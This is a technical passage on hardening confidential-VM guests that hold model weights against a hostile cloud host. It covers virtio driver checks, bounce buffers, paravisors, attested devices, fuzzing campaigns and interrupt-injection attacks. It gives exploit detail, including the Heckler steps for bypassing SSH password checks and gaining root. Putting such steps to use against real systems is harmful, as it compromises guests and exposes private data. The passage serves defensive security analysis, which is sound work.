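
Both methods conflict with a long-standing aim of operating system developers. As Berrangé noted, developers have tried to make every device work as soon as someone plugs it in, but a confidential guest needs nearly the opposite.

### How kernel maintainers classify these bugs in 2026

*The Linux Kernel threat model*, part of the kernel documentation, now sets out which bugs count as vulnerabilities. It assumes that hardware follows its specification, including the range of values that registers return. If a driver misbehaves because a device violates its specification, the maintainers treat this as a regular bug, unless the driver's documentation says the driver is hardened against hostile input. One listed example is a device that reports values outside its documented range, which is how a host would deliver malformed input.

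Tarreau (2026), in *Documentation*, proposed the new document because automated tools were producing a growing number of security reports about ordinary bugs, which had little to do with confidential computing. The exception for hardened drivers was narrower at first. The version that Khan (2026), in *Documentation*, reviewed in early May applied it only to file systems and listed fake USB devices among the problems that do not arise in production use. The current wording extends the exception to all drivers.

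The document does not mention confidential VMs, so it leaves open whether being on Intel's list of hardened drivers qualifies a driver for the exception. It also does not specifically address devices that follow their specification but return false data. Reshetova and Bilbao's document, also part of the kernel documentation, counts such devices as a threat.

When maintainers classify a flaw as a regular bug, they handle it in public, and the fix may arrive without a security notice even if the flaw lets a host take over a guest. A hostile host can read the fix and attack guests that have not installed it. A model owner who updates the guest kernel only after a security warning could leave the weights exposed to a bug that the maintainers have already fixed.

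## Virtio devices and shared memory

Intel's device filter leaves a TDX guest with five kinds of virtio driver, so the guest's safety depends heavily on how those drivers handle input from the host. Tsirkin and Hajnoczi explain in *The VIRTIO Lessons* that virtio drivers used to trust their devices because the host could already read and change all of the guest's memory, so checking its input would have achieved nothing. Linux developers began to add checks when people started using virtio with devices outside the hypervisor, such as those that run as ordinary processes. Confidential VMs need many of the same checks.

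### How a virtio device works

The OASIS standard *virtio v1.3* calls the guest's side of the interface the driver and the other side the device. When the device is emulated, the host implements it.

Setup begins with feature negotiation. The device offers a set of feature bits, each standing for a capability such as calculating packet checksums. The driver accepts the ones it supports, and can change the accepted set only by resetting the device. The driver also reads the device's configuration space, a small block of values that rarely change, such as the capacity of a disk.

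After setup, data moves through queues called virtqueues. In the format that Intel's developers hardened, the split virtqueue, each queue has three parts:

- The descriptor table lists buffers. Each descriptor gives a buffer's address and length and specifies whether the device may write to it. It can also name another descriptor, so that several buffers form a chain.
- The driver uses the available ring to hand over requests. Each entry contains the index of the first descriptor in a chain.
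- The device uses the used ring to return finished requests. Each entry contains the same index and the used length, which is the number of bytes the device wrote.

Each ring has a counter of the entries its writer has added. For a queue of 256 entries, the descriptor table takes up 4,096 bytes, the available ring 518 and the used ring 2,054.

According to the virtio standard, only the driver may write to the descriptor table and the available ring, and only the device may write to the used ring. In a confidential VM, all three are in shared memory, so the host can write to any of them.

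### Bounce buffers and one disk read

An emulated disk cannot put data directly into a private buffer. Linux therefore reserves an area of shared memory and copies data between it and the guest's private buffers. The temporary buffers in this area are called bounce buffers, and a part of the kernel called swiotlb manages them. The Linux kernel document *DMA and swiotlb* explains that developers originally wrote swiotlb for devices that could not address memory above 4 GiB. Confidential VMs use it for all direct memory access by devices, and most drivers need no changes.

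Suppose the model owner's guest needs a 4,096-byte block of the encrypted weights file.

1. The guest's disk-encryption layer asks the virtio disk driver for the block and supplies a private buffer.
2. Swiotlb reserves 4,096 bytes of shared memory and copies the private buffer's current contents there. It records the private buffer's address and the size of the reservation.
3. The driver fills in three descriptors: a header that tells the disk what to read, the 4,096-byte bounce buffer, and one byte for the result. It puts the index of the first descriptor in the available ring, advances the counter and notifies the host.
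4. The host copies the encrypted block from its own storage into the bounce buffer and sets the result byte. It puts the index and a used length of 4,097 in the used ring, advances the counter and sends an interrupt.
5. The driver reads the used-ring entry. Swiotlb copies the 4,096 bytes into the private buffer and frees the bounce buffer.
6. The disk-encryption layer checks and decrypts the block in private memory.

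Step 2 can leak data because swiotlb copies the private buffer's old contents, even though the disk is about to overwrite them. If the kernel has not cleared the buffer since its last use, the host could see data left from that use, possibly including decrypted weights. A guest kernel that clears memory on every allocation avoids this.

Bounce buffers also take time and memory. A confidential VM sets aside about 6% of its memory for them, up to 1 GiB, and a single bounce buffer cannot exceed 256 KiB. A 100-gigabyte weights file would cross shared memory in at least 381,000 pieces, and the guest's processor would have to copy each one.

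### What the guest has to check

| Part of the interface | What the host can do | What the guest must do |
|---|---|---|
| Feature bits | Offer or withhold any feature | Refuse features and modes that nobody has hardened |
| Configuration space | Return any value, and change it later | Check ranges and stop cleanly if setup fails |
| Descriptor table | Rewrite addresses and lengths that the guest put there | Rely on its own private copies |
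| Available ring | Overwrite the guest's entries and counter | Keep its own counter in private memory |
| Index in the used ring | Return any number | Check that it belongs to an outstanding request |
| Used length | Report any length | Check that it does not exceed the space the device could write to |
| Bounce buffer | Supply false data, or none | Verify the data cryptographically |

An invalid configuration value can do harm even when the driver detects it. In *VIA*, Hetzelt, Radev and colleagues (2021) found such a flaw in the virtio network driver. If the host reported a maximum packet size that was too small, the driver abandoned its setup and freed its memory but did not return an error code. The kernel therefore treated the setup as successful and used the freed memory when the host later removed the card. The researchers used this flaw to run arbitrary code in an SEV-ES guest. They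 had disabled the kernel's address randomisation for their tests, but argued that a host could work out the addresses from kernel pointers that some drivers leak.

A hostile host can also exploit a driver that reads the configuration correctly. The standard tells the driver to read a generation number before and after the values, and to start again if the number has changed. The host can change the number every time and keep the driver in this loop, but this only denies service.

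### An index of 300

Suppose a queue has 256 entries, numbered 0 to 255, and the host returns index 300. The guest kernel keeps a private array with one record per entry, and each record points to a request the guest made. A driver that does not check the index reads past the end of this array and treats whatever is there as a pointer to a request. It may then write to the memory at that address or free it. If the host can influence what lies after the array, it may be able to take over the kernel.

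A function in *virtio ring*, the Linux source file for the code that all virtio drivers share, compares the index with the queue size before using it. If the index is too large, the kernel logs an error and marks the queue as broken, so the driver can no longer use it. The guest may lose its disk or network card, but the host could have removed either one anyway.

The same function rejects an index that is in range but belongs to no outstanding request, for example because the host has already returned it. It cannot verify that the host has carried out a request. If the host returns a valid index without reading the disk, the guest will treat the stale contents of the bounce buffer as the block it requested.

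A bounds check may also fail to stop speculative execution, in which the processor predicts the result of the check and runs ahead before the check finishes. The processor discards the results of a wrong prediction, but traces can remain in its caches. Tsirkin and Hajnoczi noted that virtio drivers in Linux 6.6 (2023) did not use the kernel's macros against this problem, and listed fixing this as future work.

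### A length of 65,535

Suppose the guest supplies a 1,500-byte buffer for a network packet, and the host reports that it wrote 65,535 bytes. A driver that doesn't check this length treats the 64,035 bytes of guest memory after the buffer as part of the packet. The driver may crash, or pass private data to a program that sends it back over the network. If the driver copies all 65,535 bytes into another 1,500-byte buffer, it also overwrites whatever follows that buffer.

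The host can falsify a buffer's length in either the used ring or the descriptor table. Hetzelt and colleagues found that when swiotlb copied data back to a private buffer, it used the length in the shared descriptor, which the host could change after the driver had set it. This let the host overwrite private memory with any amount of data, and it affected every virtio driver. Linux now prevents this by keeping private copies of the addresses and lengths it needs. Swiotlb also compares the size of each copy with the size it recorded when it reserved the bounce buffer. In the example, it copies at most 1,500 bytes into private memory.

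The false used length still reaches the driver, because the shared code passes it on unchecked. Developers have tried to change this several times. Xie (2021) warned in *Add validation for used length* that virtio drivers might trust lengths from an untrusted device, and proposed a check for drivers that use the length. Wang (2021) then added a check to the shared code, and drivers that did their own check could turn it off.

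Wang's check soon broke existing devices. Pouliquen (2021) reported a device that returned a length of 28 for a buffer it was not allowed to write to. The wrong length had done no harm before, because many older drivers ignore it. Tsirkin, who maintains virtio in Linux, removed the check, explaining in *Revert "virtio_ring* that several devices were known to report wrong lengths.

In 2023, Wang proposed the check again in *virtio_ring*, switched off by default and never applied to older devices. Tsirkin declined to merge it without more data on which devices worked correctly. Wang replied that a check in one place would cover every case, which audits and testing would not. The kernel source still had no such check in April 2026.

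Tsirkin's caution was reasonable for ordinary virtual machines, where the check protects against an attacker who already has full access. Wang's argument is stronger for confidential VMs. If the check had been optional, a model owner could have turned it on for a guest with modern devices without affecting anyone else.

Without a shared check, each driver must check the length itself everywhere it uses it. NVD's *CVE-2025-38375 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes how the virtio network driver failed to do this. When the driver combined a packet from several buffers, it did not compare the reported length with the buffer's real size, so it could read beyond the buffer. Bui's *virtio-net* (2025) added the missing check. A model owner should confirm that the guest kernel includes this fix, even if the kernel has Intel's filter.

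### Taking over the driver and tampering with the data

Checks on indexes and lengths protect the driver but not the data it carries, so a driver with perfect checks will still deliver a forged disk block. Encryption does not protect a driver that mishandles an index, because the driver processes the index before anything decrypts the block.

Kleen and Reshetova rely on the application or file system level to protect data. TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic, encrypts network data and detects changes to it. For disks, their reference setup uses two parts of Linux, dm-crypt to encrypt each block and dm-integrity to store a value for checking it. Encryption alone would hide the weights, but the host could still alter the encrypted blocks, and the guest would decrypt them to garbage without detecting the change. An integrity check detects this, but it may not detect the host replacing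 a block with an older valid version.

LUKS2, a common Linux format for encrypted disks, keeps its encryption settings in a header on the disk, which the host can rewrite. Trail of Bits, a security company, has disclosed flaws in confidential computing systems that use LUKS2. The flaws let someone with access to the disk extract confidential data and modify the disk's contents. Having the right key does not help if the guest accepts a header that specifies weak or no encryption. The guest should compare the settings with values in its measured image before it opens the disk.

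Some devices have no remedy of this kind. Tsirkin and Hajnoczi point out that a guest cannot trust what it reads from an emulated serial console or hide what it writes there. Intel's filter permits the virtio console because the console's driver has been hardened, but the model owner should still disable logins on it and keep secrets out of its output.

### Data for a GPU

A large language model usually runs on a GPU, so the decrypted weights have to leave the guest's private memory. Many GPUs cannot access that memory directly. Nvidia's H100, which has a confidential computing mode, uses bounce buffers with an extra layer of encryption:

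1. The guest's GPU driver checks the GPU's identity and agrees on session keys with it.
2. The driver encrypts a piece of the weights and places the ciphertext in shared memory.
3. The GPU copies the ciphertext from shared memory, checks it and decrypts it into its own protected memory.
4. Results return the same way in the opposite direction.

The host can delay or drop transfers to the GPU and see their size and timing in shared memory, but it cannot read their contents or change them undetected. The weights are encrypted with the owner's key on disk and with a session key on the way to the GPU.

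The GPU and its firmware become part of the trusted computing base because they handle the weights unencrypted, but the CPU's launch measurement does not cover the GPU or its firmware. The guest needs to check a separate attestation report from the GPU before sending it the weights, and the owner's key server should release the key only to guest software that performs this check. The GPU driver also has to treat any unencrypted values from the host as hostile, as virtio drivers do.

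### Fewer and simpler drivers

Besides blocking unneeded drivers, a guest can disable the parts of virtio it does not need. Kleen and Reshetova recommend split virtqueues without indirect descriptors, which point to further tables of descriptors. Their kernel also disables virtio's older interface and its non-PCI version, because nobody had hardened them.

Hetzelt and colleagues' attack through the packet size shows how an unneeded driver can help an attacker. After the network driver freed its memory, the host attached an emulated Intel e1000 card, whose driver filled the freed memory with data from the host. Intel's filter would have blocked the e1000 driver, so the host would have needed another way to fill that memory.

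The interface's design also affects security. Virtio devices return an index, which the guest can check against a private list. The vmxnet3 network card instead used shared memory to store a pointer to a kernel object. Hetzelt and colleagues ran code in the guest by replacing this pointer. A guest can fix such an interface only by keeping the pointer private and giving the device something else to return.

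This approach does not require the customer to trust anything new, and Linux users can apply much of it today. But the provider decides which devices its machines offer. For example, Google's confidential VMs used NVMe storage and Google's own gve network card, and Hetzelt and colleagues found serious bugs in both drivers. If a cloud offers no virtio disk, the customer has to harden the driver for whichever disk is available.

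Tsirkin and Hajnoczi wanted users to be able to specify which devices to trust, which to use without trusting them, and what to do when a device misbehaves. When they wrote, Linux had no general way to express these choices.

### Paravisors

A paravisor is a small trusted layer inside the confidential VM that handles devices and interrupts for the guest operating system. SEV-SNP supports paravisors with privilege levels within a guest, and TDX supports them with virtual machines nested inside a guest. The paravisor runs at the more privileged level, where the operating system cannot interfere with it. It communicates with the host, checks what it receives and presents ordinary-looking devices to the operating system. Developers can concentrate on hardening the paravisor, and customers can run operating systems that nobody has adapted for a hostile host.

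COCONUT-SVSM and OpenHCL are open-source examples, both written largely in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. COCONUT-SVSM has concentrated on services such as a virtual TPM, so using it does not by itself remove the guest's virtio drivers. OpenHCL, which Microsoft develops and uses in Azure, can also translate between the host's devices and those the operating system expects.

On Microsoft's Hyper-V, guests normally exchange device data with the host through shared memory, over a channel called VMBus. Confidential VMBus lets the guest operating system communicate with the paravisor through private memory instead. This removes the host from that part of the path and avoids a round of bounce buffering. Linux developers had added guest support for it by early 2026. The guest still has to encrypt and authenticate data that comes from a host-controlled disk.

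In exchange, the customer must trust the paravisor completely. It can read the operating system's memory, so a bug in its device code can expose the weights just as a bug in a virtio driver can. On a cloud such as Azure, the provider usually supplies the paravisor, which brings some of the provider's software back into the trusted computing base. Unlike the host stack, this software is measured at launch. The customer can compare the measurement with a known build, but only if the provider publishes enough information to reproduce or inspect that build.

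With a paravisor, the launch measurement may cover only the paravisor and firmware, while a virtual TPM inside the paravisor records the operating system that starts later. In that case, the model owner's key server has to check both the launch measurement and the TPM's record, just as it has to check both MRTD and the run-time registers in TDX.

### Attested devices with direct access

A physical device could also prove its identity and then access private memory directly. PCI-SIG, the industry group behind the PCI standards, has defined the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) for this. AMD implements it for SEV-SNP as SEV-TIO, and Intel implements it for TDX as TDX Connect.

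1. The security manager authenticates the device and sets up encryption on the connection between it and the processor.
2. The device locks its configuration, so the host can't change it unnoticed.
3. The guest examines the device's certificates and measurements and decides whether to accept it.
4. If the guest accepts, the platform allows the device to read and write the guest's private memory.

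Tsirkin and Hajnoczi note that this makes bounce buffers unnecessary for the device and improves performance. A GPU could then read the model owner's weights from private memory, and the driver would not have to encrypt each piece in software.

Giving a device direct access to private memory adds the device, its firmware and the manufacturer that vouches for it to the trusted computing base. A certificate shows who made the device and which firmware it reports, but does not rule out a flaw in that firmware. With bounce buffers, a compromised network card can read only what the guest puts in shared memory, but with direct access it could read any private memory the guest has opened to it, including the weights.

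TDISP cannot protect a disk that QEMU emulates, because that disk is software running on the untrusted host. It also does not protect data after it leaves an attested device. A trusted network card still sends packets across the provider's network, so the guest needs TLS.

In 2023, Tsirkin and Hajnoczi described trusted devices as future work. Linux 6.19, from early 2026, introduced common support for authenticating PCI devices and encrypting their connections, beginning with AMD's SEV-TIO. That release did not yet let a guest accept a device or give it access to private memory, which developers left to later patches. Clouds also need suitable hardware. The H100 does not support TDISP, so confidential VMs with that GPU rely on encrypted bounce buffers even if their processor supports direct access. Nvidia added TDISP support in Blackwell, its next generation of data-centre GPUs.

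## Fuzzing guest drivers against a hostile host

Linux has too many drivers for anyone to verify every use of host data by reading the code, so developers also look for missing checks by fuzzing. A fuzzer runs a program many times on partly random input and records which inputs make it crash or hang. Most kernel fuzzers also record which parts of the code each input reaches, called coverage. They keep the inputs that reach new code and alter them to produce the next ones. *A Survey of Fuzzing Open-Source Operating Systems* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found 60 papers on the subject in leading venues. Most of them concern the kernel, which a fuzzer usually attacks through system calls.

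The traditional threat with virtual machines is a guest that breaks out into the host, as Rodionov and Deacon (2022) note in *Fuzzing Host-to-Guest Attack Surface in Android Protected KVM*. Hypervisor fuzzers therefore act as the guest and send the hypervisor bad requests, whereas a fuzzer that tests a confidential VM has to act as the host and return bad answers to the guest's kernel.

### Why the device side is harder to fuzz

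A fuzzer acting as the host usually has to wait for the guest to read something, whereas a system-call fuzzer chooses when to call the kernel and what to pass to it. What the guest reads next often depends on the last value it received. Hetzelt and colleagues' tool, VIA, treats each test input as a string of bytes and supplies the next few at every read. Intel's fuzzer works in much the same way. Reshetova explained in a message archived by Openwall (2023) that it supplies values when the guest reads a register, a port or PCI configuration space, and when virtio code takes a value from shared memory.

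Drivers read shared memory with ordinary instructions, and the host can change it between two reads. A fuzzer that fills a shared page once per test will miss these double fetches. VIA catches them with AddressSanitizer, a compiler feature that inserts a check before memory accesses. It marks long-lived shared areas as forbidden, so each read triggers the sanitizer's error handler. VIA's modified handler writes a fresh value to that address and lets the driver continue.

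Coverage is hard to measure because the hardware that protects a guest also stops the host from seeing which code it runs. All the campaigns described below avoided this problem by running the guest kernel without the hardware protection, either inside an ordinary program or in a virtual machine that the host could inspect. The driver code is the same, so its bugs still show up, but these tests can't show how a real security manager would behave.

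### Running drivers inside an ordinary program

VIA uses the Linux Kernel Library, which turns the kernel into a library that an ordinary program can load, so the fuzzer doesn't have to boot a virtual machine. It also skips the pauses that drivers make for slow physical hardware. VIA averaged 570 test runs a second, compared with about one for Agamotto, an earlier fuzzer that used a virtual machine.

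From November 2020 to February 2021, Hetzelt and colleagues tested 22 drivers in Linux 5.10-rc6. Nineteen were for devices that QEMU can emulate and three for devices in Google's confidential VMs. They found 50 bugs across 20 of the drivers.

| Class of bug | Number | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Access outside a buffer's bounds | 14 | High |
| Memory used after being freed, or freed twice | 8 | High |
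| Kernel pointer stored where the device can change it | 5 | High |
| Other invalid memory access | 10 | Low |
| Unlimited memory allocation | 5 | Low |
| Failed internal assertion | 4 | Low |
| Deadlock | 1 | Low |
| Miscellaneous | 3 | Low |

The researchers rated a bug as high severity if it could leak or corrupt guest memory, alone or combined with another bug. The rest mostly let the host crash or stall the guest, which it can do anyway. Fifteen of the 50 bugs were in virtio's shared code or in the network, disk and console drivers, all of which Intel's device filter permits. The filter would have protected a guest from most of the others.

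For 14 of the 19 drivers that the researchers timed, VIA needed less than a minute on average to trigger the first bug, which suggests that few people had tested this interface before. By the time of publication, developers had fixed or were fixing nine bugs. Some fixes only corrected a return code or added a check for a null pointer, while others moved pointers, indexes and lengths to where the device couldn't access them.

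The method has two main weaknesses. The Linux Kernel Library switches between threads only when one of them waits or ends, so VIA is poor at finding bugs that depend on timing between threads. Random data also almost never carries a correct checksum, so the researchers removed the checksum tests from three drivers by hand.

Google used the same library to test guests that run under pKVM on Android phones. Rodionov and Deacon describe three fuzzers for Android's version of Linux 5.10. One tests the virtio rings, one tests PCI configuration space, and one changes the settings that a virtio disk reports.

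The disk fuzzer found a bug that a simple test would probably miss. It gave the kernel a block size of about 3.9 billion bytes, which the kernel recorded as 2^32. The kernel later calculated 2^32 by shifting 1 left by 32 places. C does not define the result of this shift, and on x86 processors it was 1. The kernel therefore treated each block as one byte long, divided a page of memory into far too many pieces and wrote past the end of an array on its stack.

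Google's team also fuzzed U-Boot, the bootloader in these guests, which reads its boot configuration from a virtio disk. Nobody had hardened U-Boot's virtio code against a hostile host, and the team found a flaw that let the host write data of its choice outside a buffer. A confidential VM's virtual firmware may also read a host-controlled disk before the kernel starts, so the model owner can't rely on tests of the kernel alone.

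Rodionov and Deacon do not give a total number of bugs. They warn that testing on x86 instead of the Arm processors in phones can produce false alarms and hide real faults. They also warn that the library cannot run code on several processors at once. However, Google runs the kernel fuzzers continuously, so they can also catch mistakes that developers introduce later.

### Intel's audit and the kAFL fuzzer

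Intel combined fuzzing with a manual review of the code. Reshetova, Lengyel and colleagues, in *Intel® Trust Domain Extension Guest Linux Kernel Hardening Strategy*, describe the method:

1. Smatch, a tool that analyses source code without running it, starts from a list of functions that read data from the host. It follows that data through the kernel and reports each place that uses it.
2. Developers discard the places that a TDX guest cannot reach and review the rest by hand. They label a place "safe" if the code handles the data securely and "concern" if it does not.
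3. The kAFL fuzzer starts the guest kernel under a simple emulation of TDX. At the first host input in a chosen phase of the boot, it takes a snapshot of the virtual machine, and then runs that phase again and again from the snapshot with different inputs.
4. A script compares the code that kAFL reached with the list from Smatch.

The audit and the fuzzer each find some problems the other misses. Smatch cannot recognise most reads of shared memory, because they don't go through a function on its list, but fuzzing can find some of these. The audit can catch errors that never cause a crash, such as setting the guest's clock from a time the host supplies.

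*Hardening Linux guest kernel for CC* (Reshetova, Kuppuswamy and Shishkin, 2022) reports that Linux 5.11 with a desktop configuration took in host data at 26,371 places, 90% of them in drivers. In the audit of 5.15-rc1, developers labelled 1,126 places as safe and 81 as concerns. kAFL reached 86% of the safe places and 92% of the concerns. It produced 28 reproducible findings, including seven reports of out-of-bounds access and ten general protection faults, which the processor raises for certain invalid operations. The presentation lists seven patches, three of them for the virtio console driver. Intel could deal with other problems by disabling the affected code.

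kAFL reached most of the audited code during boot, but code that runs later needs something to trigger it, such as a program that reads from a disk. Intel's developers used existing test suites and small programs for this. The virtio-vsock driver, which a TDX guest can use to request a quote from the host, caused a further difficulty. Its test needed a second program on the host, so the same input did not always produce the same result, and kAFL might make no progress. Reshetova and colleagues suggest making kAFL treat every input as stable, which keeps the fuzzer running but does not make its results repeatable.

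Blocking a driver leaves some of its code open to attack because, as Kleen and Reshetova explain, the device filter does not stop the driver's initialisation function from running. In Linux 5.15 they count 198 such functions, with 5,198 places that can take in malicious data. Intel's limits on ports, configuration space and device memory restrict what the host can send to these functions. In the dispute over hardening, Kroah-Hartman told Reshetova that maintainers will reject patches based on these tools unless the submitter documents that the tools were used.

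### The TDX framework of 2025

In *Trust Domain Extensions Guest Fuzzing Framework for Security Vulnerability Detection*, Dahan, Aviv and Kiperberg (2025) applied much of Intel's method to a Linux 5.15 guest, using Smatch, kAFL and an emulated TDX platform. Four campaigns of 12 to 48 hours covered early boot, device setup, disk reads and some run-time requests to the host. The fuzzer typically reached 80% to 90% of the code blocks in the functions their static analysis had flagged.

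The researchers report five flaws:

- a buffer overflow when the host gives a very large number of interrupt vectors for a PCI device
- an arithmetic overflow in the virtio network driver
- a crash after an unexpected error code from the host
- a way for the host to influence the randomness that hides the kernel's addresses
- a deadlock when a second #VE exception arrives while the kernel is handling the first

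They fixed all five in their own kernel and found no new crashes in another 24 hours of testing per campaign.

These findings need independent confirmation. Dahan and colleagues cite no CVE entry or accepted Linux patch for any of the flaws. They also write that the fuzzer found the two overflows "once we removed all checks on hypervisor-provided integer fields". If this means they removed checks from the kernel, unmodified Linux may not have these overflows. They attribute the network driver's overflow to the campaign on disk reads, but their description of that campaign mentions only the disk driver. The deadlock finding also depends on how accurately the emulator reproduces the way the TDX module raises #VE.

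Their paper appeared almost four years after the kernel version it tested. Recent published work on fuzzing guests from the host's side appears sparse, and none of the campaigns described here tested a paravisor such as OpenHCL. Google's *intel tdx 1.5 full report* does not fill the gap, because the reviewers excluded guest code and device drivers.

### The Xen snapshot campaign

Intel's programme used a second fuzzer, KF/x, for shared memory. It runs on the Xen hypervisor and needs no fuzzing code inside the guest. Since Xen did not support virtio, the team captured snapshots on KVM and moved them to Xen:

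1. The KVM host withdraws the guest's permission to read shared pages, so every read of one of them returns control to the hypervisor.
2. The hypervisor looks at the four most recent functions on the call stack. If it has not seen that combination before, it saves a snapshot of the guest.
3. On Xen, the team runs the snapshot for 100,000 to 250,000 instructions to see how far the code gets, and chooses a stopping point.
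4. KF/x fills the 4,096-byte shared page with a test input, runs the guest to the stopping point and returns to the snapshot. It records any input that causes a kernel panic or a report from one of the kernel's error detectors.

The campaign reportedly ran about 7.6 billion test cycles in two weeks from 70 snapshots of a hardened 5.15-rc6 kernel, an average of roughly 109 million per snapshot, and found no issues. This is encouraging for the code the snapshots covered, and it is consistent with the idea that Intel's earlier work on this kernel had removed the easy bugs.

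According to OffensiveCon's *Case Studies of Fuzzing with Xen* (2022), the copied virtual machines have no disk, network, device registers or interrupts, and only one virtual processor. With nothing else running, a value in the shared page probably stays the same between two reads, so the method is unlikely to expose a double fetch.

### What a campaign without findings supports

A clean result means that a certain set of inputs at certain entry points caused no error that the tool could detect in one build of the kernel. In the Xen campaign, the entry points were 70 reads of shared pages, so the result gives no evidence about how drivers handle device registers, PCI configuration space or interrupts.

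The snapshots also covered only code that ran while the team was capturing them. KF/x identifies a read by four function names, so if the same call chain runs once with an empty queue and once with a full one, it may keep only one snapshot. Some bugs also depend on a longer sequence of events. The flaw that VIA found in the virtio network driver appears only when setup fails and the host later removes the card. A test that starts at one memory read and stops soon afterwards would probably never reach the removal.

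Finding no bugs in a driver means little when the fuzzer's coverage is low. VIA found none in the driver for the ne2k-pci network card, but it reached only 1% of the code in a three-hour test that loaded and unloaded the driver. Hetzelt and colleagues suspect that setup fails early in drivers with such low coverage. A clean result with high coverage is better evidence, but a fuzzer can run a faulty line many times without supplying the value that makes it fail.

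Dahan and colleagues use a simple formula to argue that fuzzing will eventually reach every vulnerable path. If each random input has a probability *p* of triggering a bug, the probability that *N* independent inputs all miss it is

`(1 − p)^N`

This probability approaches zero as *N* grows, but it can do so slowly. Suppose a bug appears only when a 32-bit field has one particular value, so that *p* is about 1 in 4.3 billion. After 109 million random inputs, there would still be about a 97.5% chance that the fuzzer had missed the bug. Coverage feedback can improve the odds if a partly correct value leads to new code. The operator of a hostile host, however, can read the driver's source and supply the right value on the first attempt.

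The bugs a fuzzer can report also depend on its detectors. These campaigns used detectors including KASAN, the kernel's version of AddressSanitizer, and UBSAN, which reports undefined behavior in C.

| Fault in the guest | What would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Access outside a buffer or to freed memory | KASAN, in most cases |
| Undefined shift or arithmetic operation | UBSAN, if its checks cover the operation |
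| Use of an invalid pointer | A fault or kernel panic |
| Endless loop or deadlock | A time limit on each test |
| Private data copied to shared memory | A separate check on outgoing data |
| False time or predictable random numbers | Usually nothing in a crash-based fuzzer |

VIA has a limited check on outgoing data, which warns if the driver gives the device a kernel address but would not detect a fragment of the model weights in a bounce buffer. The address randomisation flaw that Dahan and colleagues report does not cause a crash, so they probably needed manual analysis to recognise it.

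A clean result applies only to the kernel version, configuration and drivers that the developers tested. Intel's audit tool carries a label over to a new kernel only if the code expression and its position within the function still match, so developers have to review changed code again. VIA and Intel both tested the virtio network driver, yet in 2025 Bui added a missing check on packet lengths. Either the earlier campaigns missed the flaw or a later change introduced it.

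Reshetova and colleagues consider a lack of reported problems in real use stronger evidence than the number of bugs found in testing, although it comes only after deployment. It is also weak evidence for a model owner, because a host that copies the weights has no reason to report how it did so. The owner can ask for fuzzing results on the exact kernel and drivers in the guest, along with the coverage and the detectors used, and have the tests repeated after every kernel update.

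## Injected interrupts and exceptions

The fuzzers in these campaigns supply false data when guest code reads something. A host can also deliver an interrupt to make guest code run when nothing in the guest called for it. In 2024, researchers at ETH Zurich used such interrupts to log in to confidential VMs with a wrong password, and to read and overwrite a guest kernel's memory. Their attacks needed only a kernel that responds to interrupts in the usual way, not a driver that mishandles a length or an index.

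### Why the host delivers interrupts

An interrupt makes the processor set aside the program it is running and jump to a handler, a piece of kernel code that deals with one kind of event. Timers, disks and network cards send interrupts to signal such events. An exception works in much the same way, but the processor raises it because of the instruction it is executing, such as a division by zero. Each event has a number from 0 to 255, its vector, which selects the handler. On x86 processors, vectors 0 to 31 are reserved for exceptions. When the handler finishes, the interrupted program normally continues as if nothing had happened.

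A guest's kernel needs timer interrupts to share the processor among programs, and its virtio drivers need interrupts that signal when a request is complete. But physical timers and devices interrupt the host, which determines which guest the event is for and sends it a virtual interrupt. On AMD processors, the host can write a vector into a control structure, and the processor then raises that event before the guest executes its next instruction. By default, the host can choose any vector, including those for exceptions.

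On a physical machine, the processor enters the handler for division errors only after a division has failed. Kernel programmers therefore had no reason to check that a division had taken place, and the handler assumes that one has failed. In a confidential VM, the host may have injected the exception without any division error.

### Ahoi attacks

*WESEE* (Schlüter, Sridhara and colleagues, 2024) defines an Ahoi attack as one in which the attacker tricks a victim with malicious notifications, choosing both their timing and their value. In an Iago attack, the host gives a false answer to a request that the guest made, whereas in an Ahoi attack it notifies the guest of an event that never happened or that comes at a moment the host has picked.

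This definition also covers older attacks in which the host repeatedly interrupts a guest with timer interrupts and page faults and measures the effects on caches and timing. The host learns about the interrupted program, but the handler doesn't change the program's registers or memory. Heckler and WeSee, the two attacks from ETH Zurich, use handlers that do. Blocking unexpected vectors can stop attacks that depend on a handler's direct effects, but the guest needs timer interrupts, so the host can still use them to observe it.

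### Heckler

Older Linux programs make system calls, which are requests to the kernel, by executing an instruction that raises vector 0x80. Modern 64-bit programs use a different instruction, but many kernels still support this one. The handler reads the system call number from the eax register, performs the requested service and writes the result back to eax. Programs also use eax for the results of their own functions, and this overlap makes the attack possible.

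Schlüter, Sridhara and colleagues (2024), in *Heckler*, used it against OpenSSH, the usual program for logging in to a Linux machine remotely:

1. The attacker tries to log in with a wrong password.
2. The function that checks the password puts 0, meaning failure, in eax.
3. Before the login program examines the result, the host injects vector 0x80.
4. The guest kernel treats the 0 as a request for service number 0. Programs are not supposed to call that service, so the kernel puts an error code, −4, in eax.
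5. The login program accepts any value other than 0 as success and lets the attacker in.

The attack on sudo works similarly. It gives an ordinary user administrator (root) rights by changing the result of a function that checks whether the user's password is blank.

The researchers also injected all 256 vectors into a test program. On SEV-SNP, the guest received every one. Besides 0x80, Linux turned 11 of them into signals, which notify a program of an error. A program without its own handler for such a signal ends, so the host achieves only denial of service. The researchers therefore looked for programs that handle an arithmetic error by changing some data and continuing.

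| Target | Platform | Effect | Success | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSH | SEV-SNP | Login with a wrong password | 44.7% with one injection | Password login; profile from 392 boots of identical guests |
| sudo | SEV-SNP | Root access | Every attempt | Ordinary user account in the guest |
| OpenSSH and sudo | TDX | Login, then root access | Every attempt | Waiting loop added to each victim program |
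| Neural network in C | SEV-SNP | Biased training | 41.6% | Signal handler added by hand |
| Java statistics library | SEV-SNP | New data ignored | 240 injections for a full test run | Waiting loop added |
| Julia text-analysis library | SEV-SNP | Worst possible score reported | 2 injections for a full test run | Waiting loop added |

The OpenSSH result on SEV-SNP is the most worrying because the attacker needs no account in the guest. The success rate is low mainly because the host has to guess where the relevant code is in guest memory. Its page-fault tracing left an average of 2.24 candidate pairs of pages, so a guess succeeds about 45% of the time. An injection at the wrong place has no visible effect or crashes OpenSSH, which then restarts. A host that can retry would probably succeed within a few attempts.

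Tracing increased the time for a password check from 14 to 774 milliseconds but added only 1.4 seconds to booting. The researchers suggest that a host could attack while the provider is still setting up the guest, after attestation but before the customer begins to use it. By then the model owner's key server may have released the weights key, and an attacker with root access can read the decrypted weights without any change to the launch measurement.

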